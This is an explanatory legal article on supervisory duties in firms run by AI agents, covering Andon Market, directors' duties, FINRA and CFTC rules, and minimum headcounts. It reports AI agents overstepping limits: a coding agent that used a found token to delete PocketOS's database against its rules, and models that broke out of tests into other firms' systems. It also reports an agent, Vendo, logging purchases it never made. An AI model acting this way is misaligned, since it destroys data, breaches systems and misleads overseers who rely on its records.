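# Legal duties of supervision in firms run mostly by AI agents

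## What is a firm run mostly by AI agents, and what does the law mean by supervision?

An agent-run firm is a business in which AI agents do most of the operating work and a few people oversee them. An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. It can order stock, answer a customer or move money. Lawyers have long used "agent" to mean a person whom someone else, the principal, has authorised to act, so that the person's acts bind the principal. Calling software an agent does not make it one in this legal sense.

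Such firms are still rare. According to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, many companies credit AI with trimming their costs, but few if any have put an AI agent in charge of the whole operation. These firms matter legally despite their small number because rules on supervision developed in firms where employees do the work and managers watch them. Just as much can go wrong in a company with a handful of staff and hundreds of AI agents, but it has almost no employees to supervise.

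### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, a small shop on Union Street in San Francisco, opened on 10 April 2026. Andon Labs, the start-up behind it, tests how well AI agents handle real businesses. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They then gave a debit card to Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit (*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times).

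Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it works through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) adds that it has access to the bank account and the books, a set of subordinate AI agents, and standing instructions to make decisions on its own initiative around the clock. Luna advertised on job sites, interviewed about 20 candidates by phone and offered a few of them jobs, sometimes after three minutes. The founders said they watched all this and did not intervene (Leib, 2026, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*). Luna also set the wages, paying one man $24 an hour and two women $22. When a reporter asked about the gap, Luna attributed it to the man's experience.

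People do the physical work, such as opening the door, stocking the shelves and watching for shoplifters. They have also overruled their manager, Luna. The shop opened without price tags, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for prices, until the staff eventually labelled the goods themselves. Luna still sets the prices. Andon Labs is the legal employer of every worker and guarantees their pay.

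Luna refers some matters to Andon Labs. This is escalation, in which an AI agent passes a case to a human for decision. When a checkout tool broke, for example, Luna reported it at once to what it calls the Board. *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote 13 days after the opening, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to the staff schedule as decisions that no human approved beforehand. The post is weak evidence of Luna's independence, since it is Luna's own account and a reply to sceptics, but it fits what the founders have told reporters.

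The shop has done badly commercially. Within two weeks Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock, taken $2,000 in sales, and muddled the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. Schäfer, citing an article in Der Spiegel, reports that just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 remained after about four months. Revenue was about $25,000, less than the bill of about $26,000 for Anthropic's computing. The shop's real losses were probably larger than these figures show. If the revenue went into the same account, about $63,000 has left it, but four months' rent, the computing bill and the opening stock come to roughly $71,000 before any wages, so Andon Labs presumably paid some of the costs separately.

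The episode most relevant to supervision came in August 2026, when headlines announced that Luna had fired someone. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but the policy had dropped out of its memory, and it kept issuing warnings and arranging training without taking the matter further. In Stan's account, people at Andon Labs eventually stepped in, told Luna to look up the rules it had written, and asked it to judge whether the worker still suited the job. Luna recommended dismissal, and the humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, suspects that the humans led Luna to its decision and regards the whole shop as marketing for the start-up.

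Regardless of who led whom, the sequence shows that an overseer who waits for an AI agent to escalate problems will hear only about those the agent recognizes. Luna reported the broken checkout tool, which was an obvious fault. The missing policy produced no obvious fault to report, and the trouble continued for months until a person went looking.

Andon Labs has since opened a café in Stockholm on similar lines. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that its AI agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that the café had passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. He describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, but the August dismissal makes that description look too strong, at least for San Francisco. Lichtenberg also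 reports a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to another of the company's AI agents, Vendo. Overloaded, Vendo lost track of orders and recorded purchases it had not made. A supervisor who checked only those records would not have known that the items were never bought.

### From using AI to watching it

Many firms use AI heavily without being run by agents. If an employee asks a chatbot for a draft, corrects it and sends it, the employee has acted, and the ordinary rules about employees apply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes conventional AI tools from agents on this basis. A conventional tool produces a discrete output in response to a request and affects the world through a human user, while an agent pursues a goal over a long sequence of actions with limited or intermittent human oversight. The paper also gives a reason why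 a successful trial cannot replace continuing supervision. Anthropic's vending-machine agent lost money in its first month, then did much better in the company's own offices after an upgrade that included a second AI agent as "CEO". But the same upgraded system lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

Several arrangements fall between the tool and the unattended AI agent. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sorts them into five human roles, which it calls an autonomy spectrum. The definitions come from *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The examples below, set in a stockbroker's office, are illustrations.

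| Human role | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person does the task, with AI as a tool | A broker has AI summarise a fund's prospectus, then advises the client |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | A broker and an AI system build a retirement plan, each revising the other's drafts |
| Consultant | AI recommends, the person decides | AI suggests selling a bond; the broker considers it and decides against |
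| Approver | AI prepares or initiates an action, the person authorises it | An AI agent fills in the sell order; the broker releases it |
| Observer | AI acts within agreed limits, the person monitors outcomes | An AI agent trades all day under a size limit; the broker watches the totals |

In an agent-run firm, people act in the last two roles, approver and observer. Their role can vary with the type of decision. At Andon Market, the founders were observers when Luna hired and approvers when it came to dismissal. The two roles are also less distinct than they look in a table. A person who must release thousands of orders a day will soon release them without reading them, and is then an observer even though their name is on the approvals.

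According to Slaughter and May, the concerns change across the spectrum, from accuracy and over-reliance at the operator's end to consent, accountability and redress further along. The Mills Review says that firms and individuals remain accountable at every level, but accepts that accountability becomes harder to demonstrate. It proposes that the FCA develop AI for its own supervisory tasks up to the consultant and approver levels, but not the observer level. The review is non-binding advice to the FCA's board.

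### Three families of duty

A duty of supervision is a legal duty to watch over, direct and correct work that others do. A person can breach it by failing to supervise, even if they have done nothing else wrong. These duties come from company law, professional rules and the regulation of particular industries, and they differ in what they require and who enforces them.

Company law places a duty of oversight on directors and officers. A board must set up a system that reports serious risks to it and must act on the warnings it receives, but it need not inspect each transaction. Directors owe this duty to the company, so the typical lawsuit comes from shareholders who sue on the company's behalf after a disaster. The standard is hard for claimants to meet, especially in Delaware, where they have to show bad faith, such as a board that made no attempt at a reporting system or knowingly ignored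 one, and not just an honest attempt that failed. Delaware is the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The state is also considering a draft bill, not yet introduced, that would let AI agents manage companies.

Professional supervision applies to a particular piece of work, such as a contract or a set of accounts, while the directors' duty covers the system as a whole. Lawyers, doctors, auditors and engineers hold licences in their own names. They may hand tasks to assistants, but they remain responsible for the result, and a professional body can discipline a member who signs off work without proper review. The duty protects the client or patient and, especially for auditors and engineers, the wider public who rely on their signature.

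In finance and some other industries, a firm must have supervision in place to do business. A US broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers and on its own account, must maintain written supervisory procedures and assign registered principals, people licensed to supervise its business. A UK bank must name senior managers, each answerable for a defined area. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but it must show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. These duties are more specific than the directors' duty and easier to breach, and a regulator can enforce them before any customer has lost money.

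All three duties require fairly modest supervision. A person with the power to correct the work must receive enough information to know when it needs correcting, and must use that power when it does. None of the duties requires a guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

Legal duties to supervise others are hard to apply to agent-run firms because an AI agent is not a person. The US Securities Exchange Act, for example, allows sanctions against someone who has failed reasonably to supervise "another person" who commits a violation. This does not exempt firms from supervising their agents. The supervision rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, requires written procedures for a firm's types of business as well as for the activities of its people. If a firm's business consists of AI agents talking to customers, the rule covers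 those conversations.

### An imaginary broker-dealer

A hypothetical US broker-dealer can illustrate how these duties would work at scale. It has 3 people, 400 AI agents and 20,000 customer interactions a day, an average of 50 per agent. The agents answer questions, recommend investments, take orders and handle complaints. The three people direct the firm and supervise everything it does.

Each of the three people oversees about 133 AI agents, a number called the span of supervision. If all three spent eight hours doing nothing but reviewing interactions, they would have a little over four seconds for each one. They can be approvers for a few decisions, perhaps large orders or unusual complaints, but only observers for nearly everything else.

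Now suppose that one AI agent tells a retired customer that a risky note is as safe as a bank deposit. She puts $50,000 into it and loses half. Her claim is against the firm, and it depends partly on attribution, the rules by which an act or a state of mind counts as the firm's own. If a human employee had misled her, the firm would be liable, because an employer answers for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. Software is not an employee, so her lawyer may need another legal basis for holding the firm liable. She cannot sue the AI agent, which has no legal personality and nothing to pay with. For the same reason, a worker at Andon Market with a grievance about pay or dismissal would have to sue Andon Labs rather than Luna.

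The registered principal who supervises the imaginary firm's sales told the customer nothing, and the customer's loss does not by itself make the principal liable. Personal liability depends on the principal's own conduct, such as whether the procedures covered statements about safety, whether anyone sampled the conversations, and whether, if another customer had complained about the same note on Monday, anyone had responded by Friday. If the principal did these things properly, the firm may owe the customer $25,000 even though the principal has breached no duty. A principal who had not looked at a conversation in six months could face a fine or a suspension even if the firm had already repaid the customer in full.

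The two kinds of liability differ more as the number of interactions grows. If one interaction in a thousand goes wrong, the imaginary firm makes 20 mistakes a day and may be liable for all of them. The principal's liability depends on whether the firm had a reasonable way to find the mistakes and on what he or she did about those it found.

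## Who answers when an AI agent breaks the law?

When an AI agent breaks the law, the firm is the first to be held responsible. Courts, legislatures and regulators have rarely accepted companies' attempts to blame their software, though their legal grounds differ. The liability of individual supervisors is less settled and varies from rule to rule.

### Why the firm cannot blame its software

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the discount after booking. The airline's employees later told him that he could not, and he claimed the $880 difference. According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*,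 the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and rejected that idea. It held that Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it awarded $650.88 in damages, as Thompson (2024) reported in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

The decision carries little formal weight. Business Law Today points out that it does not come from a court and that the chatbot only gave information, rather than issuing a ticket or moving money.

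Its reasoning also does not treat software as an employee. Air Canada lost because it had been careless, not because it was automatically liable. By the same reasoning, the retired customer whom the imaginary broker-dealer's AI agent misled about a risky note would have to show that the firm took too little care over what its AI agents told people. Records of testing and sampling, or the lack of them, could then decide her claim against the firm as well as any case against its registered principal.

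The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, takes a stricter line. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), holds a business responsible for an AI agent just as it would be for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied the software. Breaches of consumer law can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA also expects the business to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the AI agent's dealings with customers, and to correct faults quickly, especially where the agent deals with many people or vulnerable ones. A court could read the law differently from the guidance, but the CMA is a body that would bring the case.

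The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from the state's federation of labour unions and opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet. The law firm Baker Botts gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026 and describes the prohibition as narrow.

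California's rule is narrow because it removes one defence, that the AI agent acted on its own, and creates no new liability. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must still prove carelessness and harm. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still argue about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. Where firms would once have used the autonomy defence, many will probably now argue that no reasonable firm would have expected the agent's particular act. The two arguments are similar when software finds its own route to a goal. A firm whose logs show earlier near-misses will find the foreseeability argument much harder to make.

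The EU's AI Act does not define an agent, but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an AI agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, so the Act's duties fall on the provider that supplies the system and the deployer that uses it. These may be different companies, each with part of the relevant information. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many hands problem" and doubt that requiring providers to disclose information can solve it. An agent-run firm that buys its AI agents is at least a deployer, and one that builds them on someone else's model may also be a provider.

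### The FTC chairman and the hammer

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing" of AI agents, which he regards as tools. He compared them to a hammer and said "the man who wielded the hammer" ought to suffer the consequences (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). He added that in many cases where companies had announced that an agent broke loose, the audit trails showed that it had followed instructions.

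None of this is law. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) calls it an enforcement instinct with no rule, statute or court holding behind it. The Commission's own texts are narrower. A proposed policy statement of 1 July 2026 says that AI products are not exempt from section 5, but it concerns companies that covertly steer their systems' answers (Reed Smith, *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*). The Commission came closer to Ferguson's point when it set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews, and promised to keep holding accountable "actors that use AI to violate the law" (JD Supra, *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability*).

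Ferguson dissented from the Rytr order in 2024. In his view, a toolmaker is not liable merely because customers could misuse a product that also has lawful uses; it must know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to break the law. His 2026 remarks are consistent with that position. They are unfavorable mainly to businesses that deploy AI agents, as agent-run firms do.

Comparing an AI agent to a hammer is imperfect, because an agent can do harm that nobody ordered. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. An AI coding agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database, all in about nine seconds. In doing so, it broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it. An audit trail would show that the agent had access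 to a token that could delete the database and that nothing required a second confirmation, but it would contain no instruction to delete the data. Those are failures of supervision in the ordinary sense, and a regulator could base a charge on them even though nobody ordered the deletion.

In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan infers from Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails that firms will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task, with what permissions and limits. That goes beyond what the FTC has formally required, but a firm without such logs would struggle to prove its side of a case like PocketOS.

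### Can an AI agent be "another person"?

A regulator that wants to punish the supervisor as well as the firm needs a rule that applies to individuals. Four such rules, two of them from US financial regulation, differ in what they require.

| Rule | Who can be liable | What the authority must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Section 15(b) of the US Securities Exchange Act | A broker-dealer or a person associated with it | Another person, subject to the defendant's supervision, violated securities law, and the defendant failed reasonably to supervise that person |
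| Rule 166.3 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Anyone registered with the CFTC, apart from associated persons without supervisory duties | The registrant did not diligently supervise how its partners, officers, employees and agents handled accounts and other regulated business |
| Section 130 of Germany's Administrative Offences Act (OWiG) | The owner of a business and, through section 9, its directors and certain managers | The owner intentionally or negligently omitted necessary supervision; a punishable breach of the owner's duties occurred; proper supervision would have prevented it or made it much harder |
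| The US responsible corporate officer doctrine | An officer with authority over the matter | A violation of a public-welfare statute, such as food and drug law, occurred; the officer had the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct it and did not |

The securities statute fits AI agents worst. The Exchange Act defines a "person" as a natural person, a company, or a government or one of its subdivisions, agencies or instrumentalities. An AI agent is none of these, so section 15(b), read literally, does not allow the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to sanction a registered principal for failing to supervise one.

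The SEC could get around this in two ways. It could charge the principal with failing to supervise an employee behind the software, such as the one who wrote the AI agent's sales instructions or released its orders, but only if that employee's own conduct broke the law. It could also treat the firm itself as the person the principal failed to supervise, since a company is a person under the Act. That argument is plausible against a chief executive who runs the whole business but strained against a principal who supervises one desk.

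Section 21C of the same Act probably offers a better route. It lets the SEC proceed against anyone who was a cause of a violation through an act or omission that he or she knew, or should have known, would contribute to it. If the firm violated the law through its AI agent, a principal who ignored the warning signs may have been a cause of the violation, whatever the agent's legal status. The gap in section 15(b) is therefore smaller than it looks. Its main effect may be to lead the SEC to bring cases under section 21C, which Congress did not design for supervisors and which lacks section 15(b)'s express protection for those who followed a reasonable system of procedures.

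CFTC Rule 166.3, which governs firms in the US futures and swaps markets, is easier to apply to firms run by AI agents. Its list of those whom a registrant must supervise includes "agents" and persons "performing a similar function", but the drafters meant agents in the legal sense, and the catch-all covers only persons. The rule can still reach the use of AI agents because the CFTC treats bad supervision as a violation in its own right, so it does not have to prove an underlying violation or find a human who committed one. It can argue that the firm's officers chose to have software handle customers' accounts, that this choice was itself an activity of officers relating to the regulated business, and that the registrant did not supervise it diligently. The CFTC can make this argument even against a firm with no employees, because such a firm still has officers.

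A supervisor commits an offence under section 130 of Germany's OWiG only if a punishable breach of the owner's duties takes place. The section does not specify who must commit the breach, and the authorities do not have to identify the individual culprit. This makes the section easier to apply to a business in which hundreds of AI agents share the work. But German lawyers have traditionally understood a breach as something a human being does, so a defendant could argue that a malfunction does not count. Prosecutors would probably reply that the duty belongs to the owner, who has failed to perform it whether a clerk or a program did the work. Neither argument appears to have been tested in court.

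The section also includes a causation test. The owner may be liable if sampling the agent's conversations would have caught the false statement about the risky note, or made it much less likely to recur. There is no offence if no reasonable check would have made a difference.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine reaches the supervisor most directly. In *United States v Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, president of a company that repackaged drugs and shipped some that were adulterated or misbranded. The prosecution had to show only that he had a responsible share in the transaction, not that he knew about the violation. In *United States v Park* (1975), John Park, president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, was charged after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had relied on dependable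 subordinates, but the Court upheld his conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he had not done so. The Court also noted that similar problems at a Philadelphia warehouse had already warned him that his system of delegation was not working.

Little in *Park* changes if AI agents replace the subordinates. If an AI agent managing a warehouse lets contaminated food go out, the food is still contaminated and the president still has the same authority over the warehouse. A defence lawyer could point to a passage in *Dotterweich* where the Court reasoned that a corporation can act only through individuals, which is doubtful as a factual description of an agent-run firm. But the Court used that reasoning to extend liability to individuals, and it would be odd if firms could reduce that liability by employing fewer people. An executive who learns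 that an AI agent has failed in one department, but leaves copies of it running in others, would be in much the same position as Park after the Philadelphia warning.

The doctrine covers only offences that require no guilty mind, mainly in food, drugs and some environmental law, so it would not apply to the imaginary broker-dealer.

### Offences that need a guilty mind

Many serious offences require intent or knowledge. In the United States, a company can normally commit such an offence because the law treats an employee's intent or knowledge as the company's own if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. When an AI agent does the act, there may be no employee with the required intent or knowledge.

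In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, without direct human instruction (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. Alston & Bird (2026) write that a human who knowingly did this would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that the question is more complex when an AI agent does it. The statute applies to those who access a computer "intentionally". According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that he agreed AI agents do not act independently of their creators, but thought hacking law was poorly equipped to extend liability to the agents' actions.

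Ferguson answers that audit trails reveal the instructions an AI agent was given, but those instructions show intent only where they covered the unlawful act. Someone who tells an agent to break into a named company's server has the necessary intent, but someone who tells it to pass a security test and later learns that it passed by breaking into a stranger's server probably does not.

One response is to look for the state of mind in the people who built the system. The Singapore Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over trading software that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what the programmer had known and believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. This works for a program that does only what its author wrote, but the developer of an AI agent that plans its own steps will often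 never have considered the act in question.

Another approach is to judge the use of AI by objective standards such as reasonable care rather than by states of mind, as Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Parts of the law already work this way. Under the deception standard that Reed Smith summarise, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, even if nobody meant to mislead. In US securities law, the main anti-fraud provision requires an intent to deceive, but two clauses of the Securities Act require only negligence (*Aaron v SEC*, 1980). The SEC could therefore have a case against the firm in the example of the risky note, even though no human there intended to deceive the customer. The Delaware draft bill would take a third approach by presuming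 what an AI agent knows and intends.

Rules about intent can also discourage supervisors from learning what their agents do. Suppose the registered principal learns from a complaint that an AI agent is describing the note as safe, and leaves the agent running. A human in the firm now has the knowledge that the more serious offences require. A principal who never reads complaints lacks that knowledge and is safer from those charges, unless a prosecutor can prove deliberate blindness. Duties of supervision counter this incentive by making the failure to look a breach in itself. That may be their most useful effect in an agent-run firm, where the few people in charge normally don't know what the agents are doing.

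### The liability sponge

Critics warn that a named human who is answerable for software may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that he or she could not have prevented while the firm and its suppliers escape blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. This is unfair to the individual, and it may also make the public less safe, because a firm that can pay an employee to take the blame has less reason to fix the system.

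In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, a case both sides need to explain. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that sets in when people watch automation. Uber had therefore neglected several available precautions, compared with one by Vasquez.

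Defenders of supervisory liability reply that it punishes people only for failing to take available precautions. The rules largely support this. In *Park* the Court accepted that an officer who was powerless to prevent or correct a violation has a defence. Under section 15(b) a supervisor is not liable if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and if the supervisor carried out the duties those procedures imposed and had no reason to think that others were ignoring the procedures. In its 1992 report on the investment bank Salomon Brothers, the SEC also made supervisor status depend on whether a person had the responsibility, ability or authority to affect the conduct in question.

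The strength of this reply depends on who is made supervisor. If one of the three people at the imaginary broker-dealer is a junior employee who cannot switch off an AI agent, hire a colleague or reduce the volume of business, that person can only sample as many conversations as time allows and report that this is not enough. Punishing the employee for the conversations nobody read would be exactly what the critics fear, and such a supervisor may settle a weak case because fighting it costs too much. The executive who decided that three people could oversee 400 AI agents, however, could have chosen ten people, or 100 AI agents, and so has no good claim to be taking the blame for something beyond his or her control.

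## Where does the law require a human being, and how many?

The law lets a firm run by AI agents operate without most of its staff, but rarely without any people. Company law usually requires at least one human director, and financial regulation usually requires at least two people in charge. EU technology law also requires human overseers for some uses of AI, but mostly doesn't specify how many. Nearly all the fixed minimums stay the same however much business a firm does.

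### Company directors

Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a corporation's board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". A natural person is a human being, not a company or other body that the law treats as a person. Neither an AI agent nor a company set up to operate one can therefore be a director of a Delaware corporation. According to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, California and Nevada also require human directors, and Nevada's must be at least 18.

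One human is enough, though, and the statute requires little direct involvement from that person. Directors can act without meeting if all of them consent in writing or electronically, so a sole director can do all of the board's business this way. Section 141(f) also lets a director consent in advance, with the consent taking effect up to 60 days later, on a set date or when some event occurs. A director could approve a loan today on the condition that the company's AI agent reports within 60 days that cash has fallen below $50,000. The director may revoke the consent before it takes effect, but the section does not require the director to review the decision again. Whether a director this passive satisfies the duty of oversight is a separate question.

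The rules on officers, such as a chief executive or treasurer, are even looser. Section 142 leaves their titles and duties to the bylaws or the board and does not require officers to be natural persons. It does refer to an officeholder as a "person", which makes it doubtful that an AI could be treasurer. But a firm has little reason to try appointing one, because the same individual may hold any number of offices. A sole director can take all the titles and leave the work to AI agents.

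The UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires a private company to have at least one director and a public company at least two. Under section 155, only one of them has to be human, and that person must be at least 16. A company may fill another seat on the board, according to the Act's official notes. If a company has no human director, the Secretary of State can order it to appoint one within one to three months. Ignoring the order is an offence by the company and every officer in default.

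Delaware requires each director to be a human being, while the UK requires only at least one. A UK company could therefore have one human director and two corporate directors that vote as their AI agents recommend. The corporate directors could outvote the human on every decision, and the company would still comply with section 155.

Parliament has passed a stricter rule, section 156A, which is not yet in force. It would require every director to be a natural person and make any other appointment void. The *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015 (Commencement No. 8) Regulations 2024* brought into force only the accompanying power to make exceptions. Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, a transition plan that the UK's company registry updated in August 2026, gives no date for the restrictions. Once they apply, the only entities able to sit on another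 company's board will be UK entities whose own directors are all human. Those human directors could still follow their AI agents' advice, but every vote would be traceable to identifiable people. Companies House has required new directors to verify their identity since 18 November 2025.

EU member states set their own rules on directors. Germany, for example, accepts only natural persons as managing directors of a GmbH, its standard private company.

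Some scholars regard the requirement as outdated. A post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017) argues that companies should be free to hire a "board service provider", a firm that would serve as the board, and notes that the UK placed no restriction on corporate directors before 2006. Daeenabi goes further in a Hastings Law Journal note, arguing that US corporations should have the option of AI directors. The first proposal gives little support to the second, because a board service provider would have assets, insurance and a reputation to lose, so shareholders could sue it if it neglected the business. An AI director would have none of these unless the law supplied them or made someone else answerable for it.

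### Limited liability companies

A Delaware limited liability company (LLC) does not need a board or a human manager. By default its owners, called members, manage it, but their agreement can appoint a manager instead. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* defines a manager as a "person", a term that includes corporations, trusts, partnerships and other LLCs. A second LLC can therefore manage the first, and a third can manage the second.

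The definition does not list software. It ends with "any other individual or entity", and a promoter might argue that an AI agent is an entity. A court would probably reject this argument because the other items on the list are people, or bodies or offices through which people act.

The firm does not need to win that argument. Under section 18-407 of the Delaware Code, a manager may delegate any or all of its powers to other persons, even irrevocably, unless the LLC's agreement forbids it. The Code's stated policy is to give "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract" in these agreements. The members could agree that the managing company must follow an AI agent's recommendations on prices, suppliers and staff, so that the agent would decide nearly everything without holding any office.

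The Act does require every LLC to have one human contact. The LLC must give its registered agent, the person or firm that accepts legal papers for it in Delaware, the name, business address and telephone number of a natural person who can receive communications. This contact can be an employee or a designated agent and needs no authority over the business. If the LLC names nobody, its registered agent may resign, and the LLC then loses its certificate of formation if it does not find a new agent within 30 days. Delaware does not require a human to supervise the LLC's work. Whether an LLC could exist without any human members, even at the end of a chain of companies, is more contested.

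Organising as an LLC does not exempt a firm from financial regulation. Delaware bars LLCs from banking, and a broker-dealer that is an LLC must meet the same FINRA rules as one that is a corporation.

### Two people in charge of a financial firm

Financial regulators commonly require at least two people at the top of a firm, which EU supervisors call the "four eyes" principle. The second person can question the first and take over if the first is ill, leaves or turns out to be dishonest. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive (CRD) applies the principle to banks, and its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) applies it to investment firms. Both directives require these people to "effectively direct" the business, so appointing them in name only is not enough. The UK kept a similar rule in the FCA's handbook after leaving the EU.

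The table lists these rules alongside those of FINRA and Hong Kong and those for managers of alternative investment funds, which include hedge funds and private equity funds.

| Post and rule | Minimum number | Main exemptions | Does the number grow with the business? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who effectively direct an EU bank (CRD, Article 13) | 2 | National authorities may exempt banks permanently affiliated to a central body, such as some cooperative banks | No |
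| People who effectively direct an EU investment firm (MiFID II, Article 9(6)) | 2 | A member state may accept a single manager if other arrangements ensure sound management | No |
| People who conduct the business of an EU alternative fund manager (Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive, Article 8) | 2 natural persons, committed full-time and domiciled in the EU | Managers below certain asset thresholds, generally €100 million, or €500 million for some funds without borrowing, may only have to register | The minimum does not, but larger or more complex funds may need more people |
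| Registered principals of a US broker-dealer (FINRA Rule 1210) | 2 | Firms with only one associated person; some proprietary trading firms with 25 or fewer registered representatives; waivers | No, although other rules also require principals for particular offices and activities |
| Responsible officers of a Hong Kong licensed corporation (Securities and Futures Ordinance, section 125) | 2 for each regulated activity, at least one of them an executive director | Banks come under a parallel rule; one officer may cover several activities if suitable | With the number of regulated activities, but not with the volume of business |

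An amending directive of 2024 introduced the full-time condition for fund managers, and member states had to apply it from 16 April 2026. The condition makes the minimum more demanding than it looks, because one person cannot fill the post at several fund managers at once. Delaware corporate law has no such limit, so the same person may be the sole director of a hundred companies.

These minimums made sense when a firm needed more employees to do more business. A bank that doubled its lending hired more loan officers and more managers to supervise them, so the law could set a minimum number of senior people and let the firm decide how many others it needed. An agent-run firm can grow without hiring. If the imaginary broker-dealer went from 400 AI agents to 4,000 and from 20,000 interactions a day to 200,000, Rule 1210 would still require only two principals.

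The law might require only one person. The exemption for a firm with a single associated person exists for sole practitioners, whose business is limited by what one person can do. But because FINRA's definition of an associated person does not include software, if two of the imaginary firm's three people left, the remaining one could run all 400 AI agents and still fit the wording of the exemption.

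FINRA could still refuse to admit such a firm. Under the admission standards in Rule 1014, it considers whether the applicant has enough qualified supervisors for the people they will supervise, which again depends on headcount. But it also considers the nature and scope of the business, which gives it room to object, and the general supervision rule continues to apply after admission. A regulator can therefore demand more than the minimum, but it has to justify the higher number case by case, unlike under a rule that tied the number to the firm's scale.

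Hong Kong comes closest to linking the number of people required to the work they supervise. A firm that deals in securities and also manages assets needs two responsible officers for each activity, though the same two may serve for both. At least one must be available at all times to supervise each activity. If the firm's AI agents trade around the clock, two people cannot share that duty indefinitely without long shifts and very little holiday.

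### Would the letter-box rule catch an agent-run fund manager?

EU fund law takes another approach to firms with too little substance. Under Article 20 of the directive, an alternative fund manager may delegate work to other companies, but not so much that it becomes a "letter-box entity", a manager in name only. The rule came from concern about firms that obtained a licence in one country while people elsewhere made all the real decisions.

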